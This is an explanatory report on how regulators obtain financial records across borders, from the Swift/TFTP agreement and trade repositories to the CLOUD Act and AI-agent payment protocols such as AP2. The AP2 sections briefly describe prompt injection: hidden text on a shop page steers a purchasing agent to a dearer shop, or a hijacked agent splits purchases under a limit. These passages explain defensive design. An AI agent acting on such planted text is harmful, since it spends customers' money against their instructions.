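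Most of the European reaction has been about a different arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets companies send personal data to the United States. The day after the ruling, the Austrian privacy group noyb wrote to the Commission about those transfers. TACD's *EU and U.S. consumer groups question the ability of the FTC* reports that the Commission said it would assess the ruling's effect on the framework.

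The Swift agreement is less exposed because its daily safeguards depend on Europol, Swift and overseers whom the US president didn't appoint. But it has lost, at least for now, a US reviewer from outside the Treasury that could examine classified material and publish its conclusions. The remaining US safeguards are weaker substitutes. The Treasury's own privacy officer handles individuals' requests, and lawsuits are of little use to people who can't find out whether the Treasury has their data.

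The purpose limit may also matter more than it used to. In June 2026, the Treasury widened another data-sharing scheme that dates from after the 2001 attacks, under which US banks share information with each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or fraud. *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (Sweet, 2026) reports that the new guidance gave banks more reasons to share, including signs historically tied to immigration status. The Treasury could make that change by itself, but it would need the EU's consent to use European Swift data for immigration enforcement. The overseers would be well placed to notice if it tried without asking.

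The agreement renews every year unless one side gives notice, and it appears to remain in force in 2026. Europol's programme for 2026–2028 still lists the TFTP among its abbreviations, which is weak evidence of this. The two sides had planned the next joint review for early 2024. The latest published figures seem to end in November 2021, so they can't show whether anything has changed since the dismissals.

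### Could supervisors search agents' conversations this way?

Parliament accepted in July 2010 much the same transfer that it had rejected in February. US lobbying and the prospect of a European system helped, but members could also point to the revised deal's safeguards, which were a narrow purpose, a European check on each request and a log of every search. Supervisors who wanted access to the conversations between AI agents would probably need to offer similar safeguards.

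The log of searches would be the easiest part to copy. Software could block searches of stored conversations until an official entered a case number and a reason, and overseers could read each entry. The TFTP's overseers handle about 40 searches per working day. They can usually judge a search for one name or account number quickly, but a search for suspicious changes of delivery address could match thousands of innocent purchases.

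A verifying intermediary would be harder to arrange for transactions between agents. Europol can check one request a month because one company carries most of the world's cross-border payment messages, but agents' conversations are stored on the servers of thousands of companies. There are fewer model providers, but each may hold only one side of a negotiation, and their other customers may object to a bulk transfer of data.

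The agreement's narrow purpose would be the hardest part to reproduce. Payment messages have standard types and country codes, so the Treasury can leave out a region or type it doesn't need. Conversations aren't sorted this way, and a single exchange between the two agents might contain the new delivery address, the supplier's confidential pricing and a remark about an employee's illness. To find the relevant passage, an AI model might have to read everything, which is close to the data mining that the Treasury promised in 2007 not to do. Terrorism was also an unusually easy purpose to agree on. The EU and the United States have different sanctions lists, so a European verifier might have to approve searches for conduct that is legal in Europe.

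The system the Commission decided not to build may be a better model for agents' records. The agents' conversations would stay in their own country, a local authority would search them, and only a lead would cross the border. A US investigator might learn, for example, that a German company's log contains invoice number 7731 and a change of delivery address on the same day. That wouldn't prove anything in court, but it would give the investigator specific grounds to ask Germany for the log.

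## How financial regulators share records across borders

Securities regulators ask each other for records thousands of times a year. Each request concerns a particular suspicion, and the regulator that receives it collects the records under its own country's law. For derivatives, governments went further after the 2008 crisis and made firms report every trade to a database, so that a supervisor could search the records without already having a suspicion.

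### Trade repositories

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Before 2008, banks agreed most of these contracts privately ("over the counter") rather than on an exchange. When the insurer AIG almost collapsed, a day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, no supervisor had a full list of the contracts AIG had sold or the banks that relied on them. According to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), G20 leaders agreed in 2009 that firms should report such contracts to trade repositories, which are databases that supervisors can inspect.

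Most governments wrote the reporting rules within a few years. FSB (2015) counted 19 of 24 member jurisdictions with rules in force, and FSB (2018) counted 21. By September 2019 the number was 23, according to the trade publication Finadium.

The European Union has required both sides of a trade to report it since February 2014, according to Markets Media's *FSB highlights trade reporting problems*, while US rules generally require a report from only one side. Two reports cost more, but they expose mistakes. If one bank reports $10 million and the other reports $100 million for the same trade, the repository can tell that at least one figure is wrong.

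#### One swap counted twice

Suppose a German bank and a Singapore bank agree to exchange fixed for variable interest payments on $10 million. This contract is an interest-rate swap. Each bank reports it at home, using its own reference:

| Reported in | Trade reference | Parties | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | DE-0412 | German bank, Singapore bank | $10 million |
| Singapore | SG-9937 | German bank, Singapore bank | $10 million |

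A supervisor who adds up the two databases counts $20 million of swaps when only $10 million exist. Deleting reports that look like duplicates doesn't reliably fix this. If the banks had made two identical $10 million swaps that day, there would be four reports. The correct total would be $20 million, but adding all four would give $40 million, and keeping only one would give $10 million.

The remedy is the unique transaction identifier (UTI), a code of up to 52 characters that both banks put in their reports. It begins with the LEI of the company that created it, which keeps it unique. International guidance from 2017 sets out which company creates it. If two countries' rules conflict on this point, the banks follow the rules of the country with the earlier reporting deadline.

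A 12-character unique product identifier (UPI) describes the type of contract. Without it, one bank might report a contract as "fixed-float swap" and the other might report the same contract as "rates, vanilla", so a supervisor adding up contracts of that type would miss some. The United States, the EU, the UK and Singapore had introduced the UPI by late 2024, and Hong Kong followed in September 2025.

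Companies could easily create a code like the UTI for purchases by AI agents. The Singapore supplier could put its LEI in front of invoice number 7731, and both agents could record that code in their logs. The rule about who creates the code matters more than its format, because if each agent created its own, their logs would have different references for the same purchase, as the two banks' records did at first.

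### Why supervisors couldn't combine the databases

Common identifiers help a supervisor only if it can access both databases. In 2015, members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) set a June 2018 deadline for removing legal barriers to reporting and accessing trade data. The FSB's *Trade reporting legal barriers* (2018) describes their progress as of the end of September 2018.

#### The US indemnity

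The US financial reform law of 2010 required foreign authorities to agree to cover any expenses from lawsuits over the data they received before they could see data in a US repository. Many public authorities have no legal power to accept an open-ended liability to a private company abroad. This was a particular problem for Canada because all its relevant repositories were in the United States.

Congress repealed the requirement on 4 December 2015. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps, took until June 2018 to remove it from its own rules and set up a procedure for access.

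#### Hidden counterparties

A bank in Hong Kong may have to report a trade with a client in a country whose law forbids the bank to name that client. Five FSB members (Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, Singapore and the CFTC for the United States) allowed banks to hide, or "mask", the client's identity in such cases.

Few open trades had masked names. Singapore had the highest share, at 3.4%, and the share by value was lower than the share by number nearly everywhere. But the masked trades were concentrated among clients from countries with strict secrecy laws, and a supervisor might have particular reason to examine those trades.

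The EU reported a masking rate of zero because its rules don't allow masking. That can't be right if, as banks told the FSB, they masked trades reportable under EU rules because of legal barriers in 54 jurisdictions. Banks also claimed barriers in countries whose governments said there were none, including the UK and Canada. Some probably had good reasons, such as an old client who had never consented, but others may have preferred to risk an incomplete report rather than a secrecy claim. The FSB had "limited success" in getting banks to explain.

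Client consent solved most of the problem where the law allowed it. A client could sign once to cover all future trades with the same bank. New clients usually signed with their other paperwork, but inactive clients had little reason to reply, and banks struggled to get consent from governments and sovereign wealth funds. A marketplace for AI agents could require this consent as a condition of joining, though that wouldn't settle the rights of employees whose names appear in the logs.

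The CFTC also required a substitute code, called a privacy law identifier, for each hidden client. A supervisor could then see that one bank had made 40 trades with the same unnamed client. The code seems to have applied only to that client's dealings with the reporting bank, so it wouldn't have shown that the client had made another 40 trades elsewhere. The CAT's customer codes are the same at every broker, so they can link a customer's trades across brokers.

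#### Access from abroad

The FSB counted ten members, including the EU, that in 2018 still gave foreign authorities only indirect access or allowed direct access on very difficult terms. In the EU, an authority from a country with its own repository needed both an international agreement with the EU and a memorandum with ESMA, and no country had tried to meet these requirements. The EU dropped the need for an international agreement in 2019, but the European Commission must adopt a legal act for the country concerned before its authorities can get access.

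Some repositories said that no foreign authority had ever started the process for access, so legal barriers can't be the whole explanation. Supervisors may already have been struggling with their own data, or they may have expected a faster answer from a colleague abroad.

The FSB doesn't seem to have published a comparable country-by-country review since 2018. Finadium reported that by 2019 authorities were increasingly combining data from several repositories, and the new codes have since made that easier. The legal arrangements for sharing data have advanced much less than the technology. There is still no worldwide database, and in 2026 a supervisor who wants foreign data generally needs an agreement with the authority responsible for each repository.

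### Requests from one regulator to another

For most other records, a securities regulator asks its foreign counterpart. Since 2002, the main framework for these requests has been a multilateral memorandum run by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). It had eight signatories in its first year and 129 two decades later, according to IOSCO (2022). IOSCO's work programme for 2026 puts the number at 131, and Mondo Visione (2026) reports that Belize joined at that year's annual meeting.

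Signatories exchanged information 6,359 times in 2024, up from 526 in 2006, according to IOSCO's *Annual Report*. That is about 25 times per working day. The total doesn't show how many requests failed or how long replies took.

IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2016) adds powers that the original memorandum lacked. Far fewer regulators have signed it than the original, partly because many would need new laws first. Spain, Malaysia and Kenya joined 27 existing signatories in May 2025 (Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance*).

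#### What a regulator can ask for

Suppose an AI agent run from Kuala Lumpur places and cancels orders in a Spanish share to mislead other traders. The Spanish regulator could ask its Malaysian counterpart for:

- records that reconstruct every order, including the cancelled ones, and the related movements of money
- the names of whoever owns and controls the account
- auditors' working papers
- a statement from the person who ran the agent, under compulsion if Malaysian law permits it
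- a freeze on the profits, again if the law permits it
- an internet provider's subscriber records, such as the customer's name, network addresses and session times

Only some signatories of the enhanced memorandum can supply the internet records. The memorandum lists these regulators separately, and the others promise to supply everything else it covers.

The Spanish regulator would have to describe the facts and explain why the records would help. The Malaysian regulator should acknowledge the request within seven working days, but has no deadline for a full answer. Under the memorandum, it can't refuse merely because the conduct would be legal in Malaysia, whereas many arrangements between prosecutors require the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

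#### Refusals and permitted uses

A regulator may refuse a request that would make it break its own country's law, that doesn't follow the memorandum's terms, or that conflicts with the "public or national interest". It may also refuse if its country has already punished the same people, or started a criminal case against them, over the same facts. If it refuses, it has to consult the other regulator and give its reasons in writing.

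The memorandum isn't legally binding, and its national-interest exception is broad enough to cover almost anything. Pressure to cooperate comes mainly from the other signatories, who can remove a regulator that stops cooperating. In October 2024, IOSCO introduced a handbook with timetables for dealing with complaints. Applicants also have to show that secrecy laws won't prevent them from helping. This requirement may be the memorandum's most useful feature, because some countries have had to change their laws before they could join.

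The regulator that receives the records can use them for the purpose stated in its request and for related proceedings, including a criminal prosecution. Any other use needs written consent. The memorandum covers securities and derivatives law, so it wouldn't help a US sanctions office investigating the German manufacturer's components. That office would probably have to rely on treaties between prosecutors or on voluntary help from Germany and Singapore.

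### Why states restrict what leaves the country

Financial supervisors complain that secrecy laws protect fraudsters, who can choose which country to keep their records in. Governments can address this in several ways.

#### The European Union

The EU treats data protection as a fundamental right, so it restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Otherwise, a company could end the protection by copying a file to another country. A company or authority can send the data only if the European Commission has found the destination's law adequate, if the sender and recipient have agreed on suitable safeguards, or if a narrow exception applies, for example for important reasons of public interest. An order from a foreign court or agency isn't enough by itself.

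In 2019, securities regulators negotiated their own arrangement for sharing data, including rules on security and on passing the data to others. By the end of 2024, 30 authorities in the European Economic Area and 33 outside it had signed. About 100 regulators outside the area have signed the original memorandum, so roughly two-thirds of them can't use the arrangement. Some don't need it because the European Commission has approved their country's data protection law.

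These rules protect people, not companies. In the component purchase, they would cover the names of the German firm's employees but not the price or the invoice number. The firm could send a copy of its agent's log with the names removed, which would probably preserve most of the evidence.

#### China

China restricts the sharing of records to protect state secrets and sovereignty. Its amended Securities Law, in force since March 2020, bars foreign regulators from investigating on Chinese territory on their own and bars anyone from sending documents about securities business abroad without official permission. The Data Security Law of 2021 has a similar rule for data that foreign courts and law enforcement agencies request.

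The sovereignty argument is fairly ordinary. Few countries would let foreign officials question witnesses and seize files without permission, and Switzerland makes it a crime to carry out such official acts for a foreign state. The secrecy argument is harder to assess because Chinese officials decide what counts as a secret. A broad definition can also protect a company from embarrassment.

#### India

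In 2018, India's central bank ordered payment companies to store their full payment data only in India. Its stated reason was "unfettered supervisory access", which foreign supervisors also want. A company may process a payment abroad but must then bring the data back and delete the foreign copy, normally within a day. For a cross-border payment, it may also keep a copy abroad.

India's central bank enforced the rule in 2021 by stopping American Express, Diners Club and Mastercard from taking on new Indian customers. It lifted the bans after the companies complied. Under its guidance, companies may share the data with a foreign regulator if the case is suitable and the central bank approves. The rule therefore makes supervision easier for Indian regulators but harder for foreign ones.

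### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

The longest dispute over records of this kind concerned audits of Chinese companies listed on US stock exchanges. An auditor's working papers show how it checked a company's accounts, such as which bank balances it confirmed. After the Enron scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), whose inspectors read these papers for any company that sells shares to the US public. For years, China didn't let the inspectors read the papers for Chinese companies.

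Auditors in China couldn't obey both the US and Chinese governments. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding audit papers in fraud investigations. The firms said Chinese law forbade them to hand over the papers. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, but the settlement didn't give the PCAOB a right to inspect them.

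The problem became more urgent in 2020, when Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, admitted that employees had invented a large part of its sales. That December, the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law. It requires the PCAOB to determine whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from carrying out complete inspections of auditors (Federal Register text reproduced by Justia, 2021). The SEC had to ban trading in the affected companies' shares if such inspections remained impossible for three years in a row, a period later shortened to two.

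#### The settlement of 2022

In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it couldn't inspect auditors in mainland China or Hong Kong. About 200 companies faced delisting, according to Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections*. In August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry.

The PCAOB could now choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete audit papers and question the firms' staff. TMTPost reports that it chose KPMG Huazhen and PwC's Hong Kong firm without consulting the Chinese government. Its inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they could view but not copy some sensitive items, such as personal data. The arrangement allowed China to say that its authorities had taken part, and the United States to say that nothing had been redacted.

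In mid-December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access and withdrew its 2021 findings. It credited the leverage Congress had given it, according to Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces ‘complete access’ to audit papers of Chinese firms*. That seems right, since a decade of negotiation without a deadline had achieved little. It probably also helped that, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their audit papers may have been among those China least wanted to show.

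#### Since the settlement

The PCAOB published its first inspection reports on Chinese firms in May 2023 and found serious problems in most of the audits it examined. That November it fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to PCAOB's *All International Updates*. In July 2025 it revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm over its work for Luckin and two other companies (Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025)), more than five years after Luckin's fraud came to light.

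The agreement is never final, because the PCAOB can withdraw its approval at any time, as the PCAOB's chair said in a December 2022 statement reposted by Caproasia. In February 2026, SEC chairman Atkins told a Senate committee that the PCAOB's new members would examine whether they really had robust access, amid suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). He called this one of the main issues for the board, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026).

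Inspections have continued. PCAOB (2026) lists a new report on KPMG's Hong Kong firm, dated January. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China in October. It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board. He watched an inspection in Shanghai, so inspectors no longer work only in Hong Kong. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the US side repeated that it wouldn't lower its standards and that continued full access was essential. The Chinese account, in Yicai's *证监会主席吴清与财政部副部长郭婷婷共同会见美国公众公司会计监督委员会主席洛戈泰斯* (2026), mentions only an in-depth exchange of views about further cooperation.

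Some of this could work for agents' logs. Foreign inspectors could read a log where it is stored, with local officials present, and take away notes instead of a copy. It would be harder to reproduce the leverage that came from Chinese companies wanting to stay on US exchanges, because the Singapore parts supplier has no US listing to lose.

US authorities can demand records held abroad from a foreign bank that has an account at a US bank. If the foreign bank refuses, they can order the US bank to close the account, and a conflict with foreign secrecy law isn't a sufficient defence by itself. In the bank variant of the component purchase, US authorities could use this power on both the German and the Singapore bank, but they would get only payment records and customer files.

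### Cloud companies and model providers

IOSCO's enhanced memorandum allows a regulator to ask a foreign regulator for information from "any Persons", not just licensed firms. National law determines whether the foreign regulator can obtain it. Germany's financial supervisor, for example, can demand documents from anybody when it investigates certain breaches of securities law.

The memorandum's provision on internet records also covers "other electronic communication providers". A cloud company might fit that description, and perhaps a model provider. The listed records would show who held an account and when they used it, which could help investigators match an agent's session to a trade. They don't include what the agent wrote. The memorandum covers recordings of conversations, but under this provision only if a regulated firm holds them.

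Supervisors mostly reach technology companies through the financial firms that use them. In May 2026, IOSCO published supervisory tools for AI, including suggested questions about outside suppliers and record-keeping (Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026)). EU law goes further by requiring banks to include audit and access rights in contracts for important technology services. In November 2025, EU supervisors also placed 19 technology suppliers under direct oversight, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

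That oversight exists to keep banks running, so it isn't a general power to read customers' files. It would also be of little use in the component purchase, because a manufacturer isn't a financial firm and its contract with a model provider doesn't have to give any supervisor access.

### Data that US companies hold abroad

In 2013, US prosecutors obtained a warrant for a customer's emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused, arguing that a US warrant had no force in Ireland, and an appeals court agreed in 2016. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress ended the dispute by passing the CLOUD Act. The act requires a communications or cloud provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

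If a US cloud company stored a purchasing agent's log in Frankfurt, US prosecutors could get it from the company without asking Germany. They would need to persuade a judge that the log probably contained evidence of a crime. Deliberately breaking US sanctions is a crime, so prosecutors could seek the log if they suspected that, but an honest mistake by an agent wouldn't be enough.

The act helps civil regulators much less. The SEC, for example, can't obtain a criminal warrant, so it normally demands a customer's messages from the customer. A sanctions office seeking only a civil fine would face much the same difficulty. It is also unsettled whether conversations with an AI model always count as communications or stored data under the US rules on providers.

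Like the Chinese auditors, the cloud company could face conflicting legal demands, in its case from a US warrant and EU data protection law. It can ask a US court to weigh the conflict. The CLOUD Act provides a special procedure for this, but only when the other country has an agreement with the United States under the act. The UK's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. Talks with the EU began in 2019, and neither Germany nor Singapore appears to have an agreement yet.

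These agreements also affect foreign governments' requests to US providers. US law generally forbids American providers to give the contents of communications to a foreign government, so it is a blocking law too. Under one of these agreements, British police can now send an order directly to a US provider when investigating a serious crime. But German prosecutors who wanted the model provider's copy of the negotiation would normally have to make a treaty request. In 2013, a panel appointed by President Obama found that the United States took about ten months on average to answer such requests.

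The German manufacturer could avoid most of the CLOUD Act's effect by encrypting its log and keeping the key, because the act doesn't require providers to be able to decrypt data. It could also move the log to a German cloud company with no US business. European governments and companies already cite the act as a reason to prefer local providers, so although it gives US prosecutors faster access to data, it may gradually reduce how much data they can reach.

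## Signed proof of what an agent was allowed to buy

Supervisors would depend less on foreign logs if each payment came with proof of what the agent's user had permitted, but few payments do at present. Suppose a shopper tells an AI agent to buy running shoes for less than $200, and the agent buys a coffee machine for $199. The shopper's bank sees a $199 card payment to a shop and can't tell whether the agent ignored its instructions or the shopper asked for a coffee machine and now regrets it. Panelists at a US banking conference in November discussed how banks could check what shoppers had delegated, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

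### How AP2 connects instruction, basket and payment

Google launched its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 firms, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. AP2 defines signed mandates that accompany a payment by card or another method, but it doesn't move the money itself. The current version, set out in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how much it may pay, to whom and with which card. Each is "open" while it contains only limits and "closed" once it refers to a specific basket.

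| Document | Main contents | Who signs it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basket | Items, price, shop, order number | Shop | Agent |
| Open checkout mandate | Acceptable items and shops, expiry time, agent's public key | Customer, or the agent's provider on the customer's behalf | Shop |
| Open payment mandate | Price limit, acceptable payees and cards, expiry time, agent's public key | Customer, or the agent's provider on the customer's behalf | Wallet, card network, payment processor |
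| Closed checkout mandate | The shop's signed basket and a hash of it | Customer if present, otherwise the agent | Shop |
| Closed payment mandate | Exact amount, payee, card, the same hash | Customer if present, otherwise the agent | Wallet, card network, payment processor |

The wallet is the company that holds the customer's card details, and the processor charges the card for the shop.

A customer who is present sees the finished basket and approves the closed mandates directly, without open ones. A customer who wants the agent to act later, for example when concert tickets go on sale, approves the open mandates and leaves. The agent then signs the closed mandates with its own key and presents them with the open ones, so the shop and the wallet can check the purchase against the limits.

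The customer must give approval on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls and no AI model can alter. AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in a message hijacks an agent. They therefore treat every agent, including the customer's own, as a possible attacker.

### A $200 limit on a pair of shoes

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for one purchase with the customer absent:

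1. The agent drafts the open mandates. They permit one pair of a limited-edition shoe from one shop, for up to $200, and expire after an hour.
2. The customer approves them on the trusted surface and leaves.
3. The agent puts the shoes in a basket, and the shop signs the basket at a price of $199.
4. Thirteen seconds after the customer's approval, the agent signs the closed payment mandate. The wallet compares it with the limit and releases a payment token for this purchase.
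5. Six seconds later, the agent signs the closed checkout mandate. The shop checks that the basket hasn't changed and that the shoes are the permitted ones.
6. The processor charges the card. The shop returns a signed receipt with the order number, and the processor returns one with the payment number.

Now suppose the shop adds $10 for delivery, making the total $209. The shop has no reason to object, because the item is right and the shop doesn't check the payment mandate, which contains the price limit. The wallet does check it, finds that $209 exceeds the limit, withholds the token and returns a signed error receipt containing a hash of the rejected mandate. An investigator could later see from the receipt that the agent had tried to overspend.

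The $200 limit is weaker against repeated purchases, because a hijacked agent could fill two baskets at $199 each. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate unless the earlier attempt failed, and its designers want ordinary code, not the AI model, to enforce this before anything is signed. The wallet, the network and the processor may also reject the second purchase, but they don't have to. A customer can set a total budget for repeated payments.

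An investigator could misread even the limit. The sample mandate writes $200 as 20000, in cents, but another example in the same documentation sets a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. The investigator would want to know which unit the developer had used.

### Finding the two halves again

The hash of the basket is a good key for matching records because it appears in both the payment mandate, which the wallet and the card network receive, and the checkout mandate, which the shop receives. A supervisor with the payment mandate could ask the shop for the matching basket and recompute the hash to check that the shop hadn't substituted a different one. AP2 requires enough randomness in the shop's signature, or in the hashed data, to stop outsiders from guessing the basket from its hash.

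The split protects privacy, since the card network doesn't learn what the customer bought. AP2 also lets the agent reveal only the relevant part of an open mandate. If the customer approved five shops, the chosen shop would see its own name, with hashes in place of the other four. An investigator would probably have to get the full list from the agent's operator.

AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these documents or how an outsider can request them. Its designers suggest that fetching the basket automatically by the hash would be very useful, but they leave this for later. They have also left out mandates that one agent passes to another, so AP2 doesn't yet cover the teams of sub-agents that GLEIF expects.

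Many purchases will have no mandates. AP2 is an extension in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a shopping standard that Google also backs. According to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, the extension is active only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it.

### Visa, Mastercard and OpenAI

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, deals with the narrower problem of how online shops, which block many bots, can recognise an agent that has come to buy something. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a public key that Visa lists. The signature covers details such as the web address, the time and whether the agent is browsing or paying, but not the customer's limits. A separate service, Visa Intelligent Commerce, handles those by comparing the payment with the customer's instructions. In November 2026 Visa launched a new version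 of Visa CLI, a wallet for agents. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that Visa verifies the agents through payment credentials.

Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token for a particular agent, so the network can tell that an agent made the payment. Mastercard and Google have since developed Verifiable Intent, a signed record of the customer's instructions that works with AP2. The card issuer certifies the customer's key, the customer signs the limits on what the agent may buy, and the agent signs the final purchase.

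OpenAI and the payment company Stripe use a simpler method in their Agentic Commerce Protocol. The customer confirms the purchase inside ChatGPT, as GLEIF describes. OpenAI then obtains a payment token that works only for one shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. OpenAI can sign its messages to the shop, but the customer doesn't sign anything with a personal key.

| Scheme | Who is identified | What is signed | Who keeps the record | Could a supervisor obtain and read it? |
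|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Shop, agent's key, and the customer or agent's provider | Limits, basket, payment, receipts | Agent's operator and shop for the basket; wallet, network and processor for the payment | Yes, if at least two holders have kept their parts |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Agent, and sometimes the customer | The agent's web requests | Shop; Visa separately holds payment data and instructions | Visa's records probably; the shop's web logs may be gone |
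| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Agent and cardholder | Limits and final purchase | Mastercard, card issuer and shop, each in part | Yes, but a full account needs several holders |
| OpenAI-Stripe protocol | Customer's account, shop | OpenAI's messages to the shop | OpenAI, shop and processor | Yes, in plain text, but without the customer's signature |

None of these schemes gives supervisors their own access, so supervisors would have to use their existing powers over each company. For a US authority, that is easiest with Visa, Mastercard, OpenAI and Stripe, which are all American or have large US operations.

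The OpenAI-Stripe protocol has the least cryptographic proof, but it may leave the most informative evidence. The company that runs the agent also hosts the conversation, so an investigator could read what the customer typed. AP2's mandates contain only the agent's version of the request, and AP2 keeps the customer's prompts private by design. But a chat is a less durable record, because OpenAI normally erases it within 30 days after the user deletes it.

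#### The standards bodies

Some of this work has moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that developed the passkeys that replace passwords. In April, it announced that Google had contributed AP2 and Mastercard had contributed Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO group that will turn them into payment specifications. A member from OpenAI co-chairs a related group on how agents prove who they act for, but the announcement doesn't list OpenAI's protocol with Stripe among the contributions. Nawrocki (2026) points out in *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* that the donation also helps Google stay deeply involved.

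EMVCo, the technical body behind the chip on payment cards, has published its own draft framework for agents' card payments. Visa, Mastercard and the Chinese-founded payment company Ant International are also trying to make their protocols work together (McConvey, 2026, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*). PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. That seems likely, and it would leave investigators with several formats to learn.

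### What six banks asked for

On 22 September 2026, six banks, including Bank of America and Capital One, issued principles calling for a longer record than any of these schemes produces. The record would include what the customer asked the agent to do, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after the payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Pizzolato (2026) notes in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that the banks were late, since payment companies were already pressing ahead.

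AP2 covers the middle of that record well. A bank that received both mandates and both receipts would know the limits, the final basket and the payment. It wouldn't know the customer's own words, which other shops the agent had considered, or whether the shoes arrived or were returned.

Banks that issue cards have a commercial reason to want this evidence. They handle customers' disputes and often refund the money first, so better evidence would help them pass losses to somebody else. They have also warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). These concerns are reasonable, but a record that always included the basket would show banks every medicine and book their customers bought. Releasing the basket only when somebody disputes a payment would give banks most of what they need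 while keeping other purchases private.

The card networks and technology firms don't appear to have replied to the banks directly. The closest thing to a reply is EMVCo's framework, which would let companies involved in a card payment find out what the consumer had authorized. These companies don't routinely exchange this information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

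Four of the biggest US banks now turn away customers who give their login to an agent, and large banks let outside agents view accounts but not move money on their own (PYMNTS, *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). These limits protect the banks, but they may also push agents towards cards and stablecoins, where the banks see less.

### What a signature proves

Because a valid signature ties a key to an exact text, the shop can't later deny that it offered the shoes at $199, and nobody can change the limit from $200 to $300 undetected. AP2's designers call this "non-repudiable", which is too strong if it means the customer can no longer dispute the purchase.

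AP2 lets either the customer or the company that provides the agent sign the mandate. A customer signs with a credential that an outside issuer has vouched for. If the company signs, it shows the customer the mandate, asks for approval and uses its own key. This second arrangement is easier to set up, but it is poor evidence in a dispute between the customer and the company, because the company would be vouching for itself. The company would have more incentive to misstate what the customer approved if courts accepted the view of a New York enforcement attorney, reported by PYMNTS, that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

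A signature also doesn't show that the customer understood the text. The agent drafts the mandate, and people approve long terms on small screens without reading them. If a customer asked for shoes "under $200 with delivery" and the agent wrote a limit of $200 plus permission for a separate $15 delivery payment, a hurried customer might approve it. The trusted surface ensures that the screen displays the mandate accurately, but not that the mandate matches the request.

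A manipulated agent can also produce a complete set of valid signatures. Suppose the customer permits any of three shops, and hidden text on one shop's page makes the agent ignore the other two, which sell the same shoes for $120. The agent pays $199, which is within the customer's limit. AP2's designers accept this risk and aim only to cap the damage, which is sensible when nobody can prevent the manipulation. But the mandates would look the same whether the agent had been manipulated or the other shops had run out of stock. An investigator would need the agent's activity log to tell which had happened.

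The shop's signature shows what the shop offered, but the offer may still be false. A seller's agent can sign a basket of "limited edition" shoes that are counterfeit, or that don't exist.

In the purchase of components, AP2, like GLEIF's credentials, would make it hard for an outsider to run an agent in the German manufacturer's name. If the supplier's signed basket included the delivery address, the US authority would also know that the manufacturer's agent had approved that address, but not who had proposed it or why.

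AP2 wouldn't have stopped the change of address either. It has ready-made limits for items, shops, amounts and dates, but none for where the goods go. Developers can define new limits, and one on delivery addresses seems an obvious addition. But under AP2's rules, a company that doesn't recognise a limit has to treat the purchase as failing it, so the manufacturer's agent could buy only from suppliers whose software supported the new limit.

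### When the same mandate crosses a border

Courts in different countries may give the same signature different weight. In the EU, a "qualified" electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, but it requires a certified signing device and an approved provider. A key on a customer's phone will usually produce a lower grade of signature, which a court must consider but can give less weight. US federal law accepts almost any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person uses intending to sign.

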